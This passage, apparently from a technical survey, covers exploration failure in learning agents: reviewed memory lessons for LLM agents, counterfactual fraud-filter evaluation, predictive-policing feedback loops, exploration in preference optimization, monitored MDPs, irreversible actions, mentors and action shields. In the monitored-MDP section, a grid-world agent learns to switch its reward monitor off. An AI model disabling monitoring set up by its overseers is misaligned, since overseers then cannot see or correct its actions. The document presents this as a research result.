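| Execute–Distill–Verify | 5% | 85.1% |

The models were MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7, which are older than the ones Nakayashiki tested. Building the memory used 85 percent more tokens than self-reflection, but later tasks used 21 percent fewer tokens than with no memory.

The review step accounts for only part of the gain. On retail tasks that the agents had already attempted while building the memory, the success rate was 82.2 percent with no memory, 87.1 percent with the design without reviews, and 88.6 percent with the full design. The reviewers also reject some correct lessons. Of 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct, and the reviewers kept about 66 of those and about 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Individually, the two reviewers would have passed 40 and 32 percent of the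 wrong lessons. Together they passed 12 percent, close to the 13 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Two reviewers that shared the same misconceptions would catch far fewer wrong lessons.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how a false lesson affects later work. In 60 runs on selected tasks, the agent repeated the lesson's error 50 percent of the time and succeeded 40 percent of the time. After the researchers removed the lesson, the agent still made the error in 30 percent of runs and succeeded in 55 percent. With a corrected lesson, it made the error in 20 percent and succeeded in 65 percent. So correcting a false lesson can help more than deleting it, at least when the agent is prone to the error anyway.

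The reviewers in this design can miss exploration failure because they only read existing records and never rerun the task to test a lesson. If all four attempts avoided a good action, their agreement is no evidence of how good that action is.

### Rules for admitting and retiring lessons

A designer first has to decide what to store, and the more cautious choice is to keep records of past attempts and discard written advice. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested an agent that kept full records, wrote advice for a new task when that seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards. Averaged over three benchmarks and three openly available models, this agent solved 59.9 percent of new tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that stored only records and 49 percent for those that stored only lessons. Saving the advice instead of discarding it lowered success most with Llama-4-Scout, from 54.7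 to 26.7 percent on household tasks. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, success fell from 96 to 92.7 percent.

These results don't contradict the success of Execute–Distill–Verify, because the stored lessons in this comparison had not passed an independent review. No study has compared the two designs directly. Until one does, a sensible default is to keep the records and store a lesson permanently only after it passes an independent review.

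A stored lesson should include its evidence. The format in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each important decision to the observation that supports it and requires each piece of advice to state when it does and doesn't apply. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a rule that a lesson like "this call is unreliable" must cite specific failures, for example three. The lesson should also include the number of successes, since a tool that works 85 percent of the time will fail about three times in 20 uses.

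Lessons should give actual results as well as rankings, because an agent that remembers only that option A did worse than option B can't tell whether A would do better than C. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) added explicit comparisons to the records read by GPT-4 and three other models of that period. Accuracy rose from 74.6 to 81.5 percent on familiar pairs of options but fell from 77.1 to 73.4 percent on a test made up mostly of new pairings.

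Having the agent that did the task write the lesson costs least, but Zhu and colleagues' results support using a model that saw several attempts and made none of them. If that costs too much, a designer can at least use neutral wording and allow the answer that nothing needs to change. Reviewers should come from different model families.

Lessons that tell an agent to avoid something need the strictest rules, because an agent that follows them gathers no evidence against them. Suppose a tool fails 15 percent of the time, and the software stores "avoid this tool" only after three failures in a row. Over 1,000 uses, about three such runs will still begin by chance. A strict rule for storing lessons therefore only delays false ones, so these lessons also need an expiry date.

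Zhu and colleagues don't specify when a lesson should expire, but the same example suggests a simple rule. The lesson expires after every 100 tasks, and before renewing it, the agent has to try the tool once in a setting where failure would be harmless. A false lesson has a 15 percent chance of surviving the first retry and a 2 percent chance of surviving two. If the tool really is broken, the retries waste one call per 100 tasks. To limit error reproduction, the software should also log which lessons the agent had read before each attempt, so that when a lesson turns out to be false, the designer can find the records it may have affected.

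Agents may learn better when old results lose weight slowly. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's agent used past outcomes to choose how to turn its records into advice, and the researchers tested four settings for how quickly those outcomes lost weight. The agent succeeded on 96 percent of household tasks when an outcome's weight halved after about 350 further entries, 87.3 percent when it halved after 69, 90 percent when it halved after 34, and 88.7 percent when it never fell. This pattern is too irregular to establish an exact best rate.

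Finally, the designer can have an external algorithm choose what to explore instead of the language model. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, prompting agents to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than picking peers at random, while an external upper-confidence rule with the same information improved the agents' results. An external rule works best when the software can list the options and score each result soon afterwards. When the possible actions are too varied to list, an algorithm can choose among a few broad approaches. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou used an algorithm to choose between showing the agent its raw records and giving it one of three kinds of advice written from them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the algorithm beat both random selection and always using any one kind of advice on the two benchmarks tested.

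## Designing oversight that supplies the missing evidence

Once the two-action agent has dropped B at an estimate of 0.48, its own results will never show that B is worth 0.6. An overseer can report what B would have paid, make the agent try B now and then, replace the latest rewards with a long-run average, or show the agent what someone else chooses. Which of these helps depends on what the agent lacks. If it has tried B a hundred times and a few recent failures lowered its estimate, the long-run average corrects the estimate without new trials. If it has tried B once, the average is that one result, and the agent needs new evidence.

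### Revealing what the other action would have paid

The most direct design is full feedback, where the agent sees the result of every action, including those it didn't take, as when the van program gets both roads' times from the traffic news. The agent's estimate of B can still dip below 0.5, but each dip ends because results from B keep arriving. Full feedback also let most of Rich and Gureckis's participants learn the correct rule.

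This design works only if the outcome exists whatever the agent does and someone can observe it. The river road, for example, has a travel time every morning whether or not the van takes it. But a rejected loan application has no repayment record, and if the lender uses its own model's prediction instead, it trains the model on the model's errors.

Full feedback may also fail to help a learner who gives too much weight to the latest result. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich, in *Recency, Records and Recaps* (2014), had people buy objects from a computerized seller. Each object was worth a random amount between 0 and 10 to the seller and 3 more than that to the buyer. The buyer made one offer without knowing the object's value, and the seller accepted if the offer was at least its value to the seller.

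The best offer is 3. The seller accepts it 30 percent of the time, and the object is then worth 4.5 to the buyer on average, so the buyer gains 1.5 per purchase, or 0.45 per round. The seller accepts an offer of 5 half the time, but the buyer gains only 0.5 per purchase, or 0.25 per round, because the seller keeps the most valuable objects. In the last 10 of 30 rounds, people still offered 5.15 on average and earned about a tenth of what the best offer would have earned.

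A single round gives little evidence of whether an offer is good. A buyer who offers 5 makes a profit in 30 percent of rounds and a loss in 20 percent, while a buyer who offers 3 gets nothing in 70 percent of rounds. Yet people reacted strongly to each result, and after a rejection they raised their next offer by 0.4 on average. When Fudenberg and Peysakhovich told 75 new participants the value of every object, including those they had failed to buy, the offers hardly changed. A very high or low value changed the next offer but had no measurable effect on the two after that.

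A final experiment with 273 people compared three kinds of feedback:

| What buyers saw after each round | Average offer in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| One sale, including the value of a rejected object | 5.02 |
| Ten sales at once, each in full | 5.22 |
| Ten sales at once, as averages | 4.02 |

The buyers in the last two groups made the same kind of decision with the same number of sales, so the improvement came from the averages, not the extra data. Those buyers saw only their average profit and the average value of what they had bought. They still offered too much but earned significantly more than the others.

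The participants were people, but Akke and colleagues saw a similar effect in language model agents, which explored more when a statistical tool replaced the list of raw results. Averages take little computation, but they cover only the actions that the learner took and are slow to reflect changes in the environment. An overseer should therefore give the number of trials and their dates along with each average.

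### Trying a random share of rejected cases

When an outcome exists only if the agent acts, someone has to act to produce the evidence. This problem arises in lending, recruiting and fraud filtering. Valdrighi and colleagues call learning only from the accepted cases a naive solution. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) treats lending as a bandit problem with two actions, in which rejecting an applicant always gives a reward of 0. The lender thus resembles the agent that has learned A's reward and still has to learn about B, except that every applicant is different.

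One remedy is to accept a small random share of the cases the agent would reject. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified problem without individual features. In one version, the best policy keeps accepting people with some probability, whatever the current estimate about them.

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 card payments. It allows 90,000, of which 900 turn out to be fraudulent, and flags the other 10,000 for blocking. Of the flagged payments, 6,000 are fraudulent and 4,000 are legitimate, but nobody knows this. The overseer lets a random 2 percent of them through. Of these 200 payments, about 120 turn out to be fraudulent and 80 legitimate.

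The overseer now has results for 90,200 payments, including 89,180 legitimate ones. The filter would have blocked only 80 of the legitimate ones, so a direct count puts its error rate at about one legitimate payment in 1,100. The actual rate is 4,000 out of 93,100, or one in 23. The direct count is too low because every allowed payment entered the record, while each blocked payment had only a 2 percent chance of entering it.

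The correction divides each observed result by its probability of being observed:

estimated total = sum of (observed result ÷ probability of observing it)

An allowed payment counts once, because its probability of going through was 1. A payment from the random trials counts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times, so the 80 legitimate ones stand for 4,000 and the 120 fraudulent ones for 6,000. These totals are right on average because each blocked payment has a 2 percent chance of counting 50 times, so on average it counts once. The share of legitimate payments in the trials, 80 out of 200, is already a fair estimate of the share among blocked payments without weighting. The weights matter when the overseer combines the trials with other results, trains a model on both, or tries some cases more often than others.

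Small probabilities make the estimate unreliable because a few heavily weighted cases then determine it. The table shows how different trial rates affect the estimated number of legitimate payments among the 10,000 blocked ones. The true number is 4,000.

| Share of blocked payments tried | Weight of each trial | Frauds let through | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 600 | 190 |
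| 2% | 50 | 120 | 443 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 30 | 892 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 1,999 |

In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe used this method. Without it, he said, a team can train a fraud model, deploy it, and find a year later that a new model trained the same way does much worse in validation, although fraudsters have not changed enough to explain the drop. The old model has been blocking payments, so the new training data lacks their outcomes.

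In Manapat's simplest version, the company lets through 5 percent of the payments it would block. A better version concentrates the trials on payments the filter is least certain about. The system might allow 30 percent of payments that score just above the blocking threshold, but only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. It logs the probability of allowing each payment so analysts can compute the weight later. They can then use the same record to test any number of new models or thresholds without running a separate trial for each.

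Stripe ran into the variance problem when it tracked its filter's accuracy over the past 90 days. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. Manapat also warned that the trials must be independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so the system should make one random decision for the whole session.

When random trials are unacceptable, differences between human decision-makers can supply some of the evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests this on home loan data by randomly assigning cases to ten simulated decision-makers, such as bank officers. If strict and lenient officers receive similar applicants, the lenient officers' loans show what would have happened to some of the applicants the strict officers reject. Outcomes remain unknown for applicants whom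 every officer rejects, and reweighting the data cannot fill this gap because those applicants have zero probability of approval.

### Police patrols that confirm their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then discover crimes in the places they visit, and these discoveries go into the records behind the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop with an urn of coloured balls:

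1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
2. Every day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides which area the officer patrols.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols that go to A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Where it settles depends on early discoveries, and no one can tell from the records that the crime rates are equal.

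In the urn model, if crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With crime rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, a fair division would send only 52 percent of patrols to B, but B's share approaches 100 percent. B's share grows very slowly, however. When B's rate is 1.1 times A's, the odds in B's favour grow as the tenth root of the number of records in A, so going from equal odds to nine to one takes a 3.5-billion-fold increase in those records. With rates this close, early luck matters far more in practice.

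The effect appears much faster when differences are larger and memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, which started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round, giving the urn an effective memory of about 100 days. In proportion to crime, the first area should get 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days. Forgetting speeds this up because it keeps the total number of balls small, so each new record has more influence.

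The proposed correction discards an area's records in proportion to how often patrols visit it. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. Suppose patrols visit A on 900 days and B on 100, and both have a crime rate of 10 percent. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which is 9 from each. Dividing each area's count by its share of patrols, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, would also work, since 90 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both equal 100. This method uses all 100 records, while the discarding rule throws away 82 but needs no change to the prediction software.

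Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a model of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other cities were using. They simulated 300 years with each version. Patrol allocations varied wildly between runs without the filter, but fluctuated around the correct ratio with it, though they remained noisy. The simulated patrols chose areas at random in proportion to the predictions, whereas PredPol normally sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions. If the other areas have no chance of a visit, they produce no records for the filter to use.

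Residents' crime reports are a partial remedy, because they can come from areas without patrols. If reported crimes and crimes discovered by officers have equal weight, the urn model's equations give the first Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct 56.7 percent. This assumes that people in both areas report crimes at the same rate, and that officers find crimes in proportion to how many occur. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. If officers record offences in one neighbourhood that they ignore in another, the corrected records will contain the same bias.

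### Showing the agent someone else's choices

An overseer who can't reveal outcomes can still show the agent that others take the action it avoids. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) tested this in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, using the bee task described earlier, in which people get trapped by relying on only one of the two relevant features. After learning alone, participants continued with a partner and saw the partner's choices but not the results.

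Some partners used the correct two-feature rule. Others judged bees only by the relevant feature that the trapped person ignored, so they avoided different harmless bees. Both kinds of partner approached bees that the trapped person was wrongly avoiding. The table shows how many trapped people then learned the correct rule.

| Partner | Human partner, choices only | Programmed partner, choices only | Programmed partner, choices and written rule |
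|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct rule | 1 of 7 | a third of 25 | 80% of 25 |
| Uses a different one-feature rule | no significant effect among 8 | under 10% of 24 | over 30% of 32 |
| No partner's choices shown | fewer than 1 in 7 of 48 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The large improvement from a written rule suggests that people had trouble working out the reason for their partner's choices. The groups are small, but the difference between a third and 80 percent is hard to attribute to chance. Inattention doesn't explain the failures, because over 90 percent of people in the second experiment missed at most one of 12 questions about what their partner had just done.

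A partner with a different one-feature rule may also look incompetent. Someone who avoids all spotted bees knows eight bees that reliably give points, but this partner avoids four of them. The trapped person may then ignore the four harmless spotted bees that the partner approaches. More than 15 percent of trapped people who read this kind of partner's rule copied it, replacing one false belief with another.

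An overseer who gives demonstrations should therefore explain the rule behind them and, where possible, show the results. Copying choices may not be enough for AI systems either, since the models that Chen and colleagues trained to imitate a good exploration algorithm were still prone to stop exploring too early. If a demonstrator also avoids an action that the agent wrongly avoids, the demonstrations will seem to confirm the agent's mistake.

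### Preferences cover only the answers people see

The overseer can lack evidence too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters can't choose an answer the model never produces.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in online direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The model then trains on all the comparisons so far, with a penalty of weight β that keeps it close to its starting version. The paper calls this approach passive exploration because the answers vary only through the model's own random sampling.

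An agent that learns from recent feedback can provably fail to explore even when there are only two possible answers. For some starting models, there is a substantial chance that every version produced in the first ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable score. That is about 134,000 rounds with β = 0.01 and about 36 billion with β = 0.005.

A weak penalty makes this worse because the best policy can then favor answers the starting model almost never gives. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in 100,000 attempts, and that answer earns 0.5 more reward than the usual one. With β = 0.01, the penalty for always giving that answer is 0.01 × ln(100,000), or about 0.115, which is less than the 0.5 gain, so the switch is worthwhile. But at two answers per round, the starting model would produce it only about once in 50,000 rounds.

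XPO changes training in two ways. It takes one of the two answers in each comparison from the starting model, and it adds a term to the training objective, with weight α, that lowers the probability of the starting model's answers. If raters clearly prefer one of these answers, their comparisons outweigh the term. Otherwise, some of that answer's probability moves to answers the model has rarely or never tried. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that this works like an upper-confidence bonus, since it overestimates the rewards of uncertain answers. However, it doesn't require counting how often each answer has been tried.

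Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, XPO gets close to the best policy with a manageable number of comparisons, even if the starting model rarely gives good answers. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

Later work tries to reduce the number of comparisons further. In the usual model of preferences, the chance that a rater picks the better answer depends on the difference in reward. If the difference is 10, the worse answer wins only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so raters' choices provide almost no evidence of whether the difference is 10 or 12. The guarantees for some earlier methods therefore required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods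 that avoid this by using how often raters prefer the model's answers as the measure of success, with an exploration bonus suited to that measure.

Active exploration makes raters judge unfamiliar answers. Xie and colleagues argue that this is often feasible because people can check a proof or a program more easily than they can write one. But their guarantee assumes that rater errors are random. If raters consistently mark down a correct but unusual proof, the model will find the proof and then learn to avoid it.

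### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

Even a reliable overseer can't watch all the time. If a supervisor who scores a robot's work goes home at six, the robot's later actions are still good or bad, but no one scores them. An agent that records a missing score as zero can drop a good action just because some of its scores are missing. If action B is worth 0.6 but the agent sees B's reward only half the time, it records an average of 0.3 for B, below the 0.5 it records for A.

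A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor to the usual states, actions and rewards. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or marks it as unobserved. The agent can influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button or working where there are sensors. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes unobserved rewards from partial observability, in which the agent can't fully see the state of its environment.

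A bonus for uncertain rewards may not be enough here. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes either coin could be worth the maximum, so it takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the coin's value, so it makes the same choice next time. To learn which coin is better, it first has to press the button, which earns no reward.

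Kazemipour and colleagues' agent therefore uses two kinds of episode. In most episodes, it maximizes reward and assumes that any reward it has never seen has the lowest possible value. In the others, it ignores ordinary reward and tries to observe the rewards it hasn't seen yet. Each failed attempt lowers an action's priority, because the agent uses an upper limit on the chance of seeing the reward, and that limit is 1 − e^(−c/n) after n failures. With c = 3, the limit is 26 percent after ten failures and 3 percent after a hundred. The number of observing episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With natural logarithms, that would be about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 9 of the first 10,000.

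In one test, the agent moved around a grid with a treasure worth 1 point, gold worth 0.1, a snake that subtracted 10 and some squares whose rewards it could never see. Monitoring subtracted 0.2 points per step and revealed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The agent learned to go to the treasure, avoid the squares with hidden rewards and switch monitoring off. The best earlier method kept visiting those squares and lost 10 points on each. The new agent did better on 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well on the other five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30 percent fewer steps in the grid test.

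These problems were all small enough for the agent to count every combination of state and action, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand for each problem. Assuming the worst can also make the agent permanently avoid a good action. If a hidden square contained a second treasure, the agent would stay away, and without a way to see that reward, it could never learn of its mistake.

When an overseer can score at least some outcomes, the agent's learning speed depends largely on the share scored. Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of steps in which the agent does significantly worse than it could. This limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing the reward for an action. Raising that chance from 5 to 10 percent for the least-monitored action halves the limit, but monitoring the other actions more often does not change it.

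## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the remedies so far make the agent retry actions it has rejected, on the assumption that a bad trial loses only a little reward. Suppose the river road has a weak bridge that gives way under one van in a thousand. A program that sends the van there once a week to keep its estimate current has about a 5 percent chance of losing the van within a year, and choosing another road afterward cannot recover it. More exploration is a bad remedy here unless something limits what the agent may try, or someone else tries the actions instead.

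### Irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if the agent can't return to the state it was in before taking it. Most reinforcement learning theory excludes such actions by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other with probability one by following a suitable policy, so it can recover from any mistake. Training in episodes has a similar effect because the environment resets after each one.

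*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that some definitions of regret also hide the problem, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its present state. A program that has lost its van has no regret by that standard, since no choice of road would now help.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of why exploration is hard when mistakes can't be undone. In one environment, the first action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

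A person can sometimes undo a mistake that an agent can't. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't retrieve it without a person's help. Their agents learn to detect and avoid such states, and call for help if they enter one. In simulated control tasks, the agents needed fewer human interventions than those trained with earlier methods, but the approach doesn't help when nobody can undo the damage.

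### Why trying everything ends in ruin

In the paper that describes a Bayesian agent that stops exploring, Cohen and colleagues also examine agents that never stop. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. They prove that such an agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause its own destruction.

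The theorem needs what they call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment brings rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to cross the bridge but crosses it only nine times, then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth crossing and then gives the maximum reward forever.
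3. The agent never makes that crossing, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual rewards remain clearly lower, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

The agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the chance. If one of them has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

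The last step depends on the No Heaven assumption. If the agent already received the maximum reward forever, the imagined environment would offer nothing better, and the agent could safely ignore it. But designers can't easily escape the theorem this way, because giving an agent the maximum reward whatever it does amounts to freezing its policy. Cohen and colleagues add that three leading asymptotically optimal agents, one of which uses Thompson sampling, try everything even when the assumption fails.

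The theorem applies less to agents with more modest aims. It concerns optimality in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the tenth crossing leads to paradise, and a designer may reasonably give up optimality in those. It also gives no time limit for destruction or incapacitation, so an agent that spaces out its risky trials could survive beyond its useful life. Finally, incapacitation in the theorem's sense can be harmless. A chess program counts as incapacitated because it has no means of destroying itself, though nobody would ordinarily describe it that way.

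An agent that avoids every untried action may still stay wrong forever, but trying them all may ruin it. It can't tell from its own record which untried actions are dangerous, just as an agent with a dogmatic prior can't discover that the disaster it expects wouldn't happen. It has to learn which actions are dangerous from an outside source, such as its designers, a mentor or a simulator.

### Letting a mentor explore

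Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from the result. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20 percent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts for itself, it can still walk into a trap because it has generalized badly.

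*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness. It describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. For example, suppose action A is worth 0.5 in every model, while action B is worth 0.9 in a model with 70 percent probability, is worth 0.6 in one with 27 percent, and ends all reward in one with 3 percent. With β at 95 percent, the agent keeps only the first two models, and it takes B because B is worth at least 0.6 in both. With β at 99 percent, it also keeps the third model, so it takes A.

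To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's policy would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst case plus a random margin. For example, suppose the agent's worst case is 0.5, and it draws a world where B is worth 0.9 and a mentor who always takes B. The mentor's advantage is 0.4, so if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20 percent chance of deferring. The agent also defers whenever all its own options have a worst case of zero.

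In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring at any step falls to zero. If β is high enough, the agent's own actions will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, though the mentor's might. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but the agent's models must be complex enough to detect it. The proof uses a model that matches reality until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence counts against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account.

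The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If that model starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, the theorem needs a β of 99.999 percent to keep the chance of an unprecedented event below 1 percent. Letting the agent observe the mentor first can raise the model's probability and so reduce the β required. The mentor need not be an expert, but designers must trust them not to cause the disaster, and the agent must consider the mentor's actual policy possible. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the total number of requests, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

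Kosoy proves numerical bounds for a narrower problem, in which the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The agent uses posterior sampling to choose a new policy at regular intervals. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action in that state. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor. Because the advisor never enters a trap, any action the advisor might take is safe. In the two-action example, the agent learns which action to avoid after one delegation.

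Kosoy's agent needs surprisingly little help from its advisor. If its planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on delegations grows only tenfold. The bound on total regret grows a thousandfold, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. But both bounds grow faster than the number of hypotheses the agent considers, and one of those hypotheses must be true. The advisor must also avoid traps and, in every state, take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability.

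In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that rarely see exactly the same situation twice. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, an agent might face 10,000 situations in which the safe choice between two actions follows no pattern. If it asks for help in 1,000 of them, it will guess wrong in about half of the rest. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding one.

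The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations. A treatment that is safe for a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be about as safe for one with a 3.1-millimetre spot. The algorithm then works like this:

1. The agent asks the mentor at random times and learns to predict the mentor's choices.
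2. In each new situation, it predicts what the mentor would do.
3. It looks for a similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks again.

The first step keeps wrong predictions rare, and the third limits the damage from each one. As the planned running time grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to environments where actions change later situations, and shows that the agent's average reward also approaches the mentor's.

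The agent's need for help falls very slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe. Leaving out constants, the 2025 limit on requests for help over a million steps is about 32,000 if a situation takes one number to describe and 530,000 if it takes ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

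A mentor can also pass on an exploration failure. If the van program's mentor always takes the ring road out of habit, a very cautious agent will do the same. Cohen and Hutter prove that if their agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, but only because the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Designers should ask mentors to vary their choices among the actions they know are safe.

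Another option is to let the agent act and have a person block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the person can recognize the danger, since it interferes least with the agent. But people may avoid some disasters only because the steps leading to them are too complicated to take by accident. A person might not recognize those steps when an agent proposes them.

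### Simulators and isolated test environments

A simulator makes failures reversible, because the designer can restart it. It can also provide far more trials than a mentor could. If an action causes no disaster in about 750 independent trials, the designer can be 95 percent confident that its risk of disaster is below 0.4 percent per trial.

This covers only the dangers that the simulator reproduces. If its designers left out a bridge's weight limit, a million safe simulated crossings would not show whether the real bridge would hold. Kosoy notes that a simulation may miss important details of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues argue in both papers that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after training. Comparing the simulator's predictions with the real results of harmless actions can expose some errors, but not necessarily the ones that matter for rare disasters.

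Software agents can avoid part of this problem by exploring in an isolated test environment that runs the real programs on copied data. An agent can then learn what a deletion command does without losing any original files. The test still leaves out anything outside the isolated system, such as a customer who depends on the deleted file.

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Similarly, a designer can start with an environment that allows only recoverable mistakes and gradually add real consequences.

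### What an action filter can hide

An action filter, or shield, checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In one design from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the filter gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The filter in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and uses a default policy if no safe action remains. Where every action carries some risk, the filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks actions that are riskier than the safest one by more than a set margin. If the safest action had a 1 percent risk and the margin were 2 percentage points, the filter would block any action with a risk above 3 percent.

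Filters can help an agent learn by keeping it from spending time on dangerous actions that serve no purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports safer and faster learning with a shield, and finds that even an overly restrictive one helps agents get started. But an inaccurate filter can cause an exploration failure by blocking the best action. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) proposes treating unexplored behaviour as unsafe only after training, because doing so during training would prevent exploration. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrives, but still finds a trade-off between safety and exploration. Designers should therefore measure how much a filter allows, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which reports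 both safety and the share of actions allowed.

A filter can also make an agent look as if it is exploring when it isn't. For example, an agent might propose actions A, B, C and D equally often while the filter replaces B, C and D with A. The proposals have the highest possible entropy for four actions, but the executed actions have zero entropy, so the agent learns only about A.

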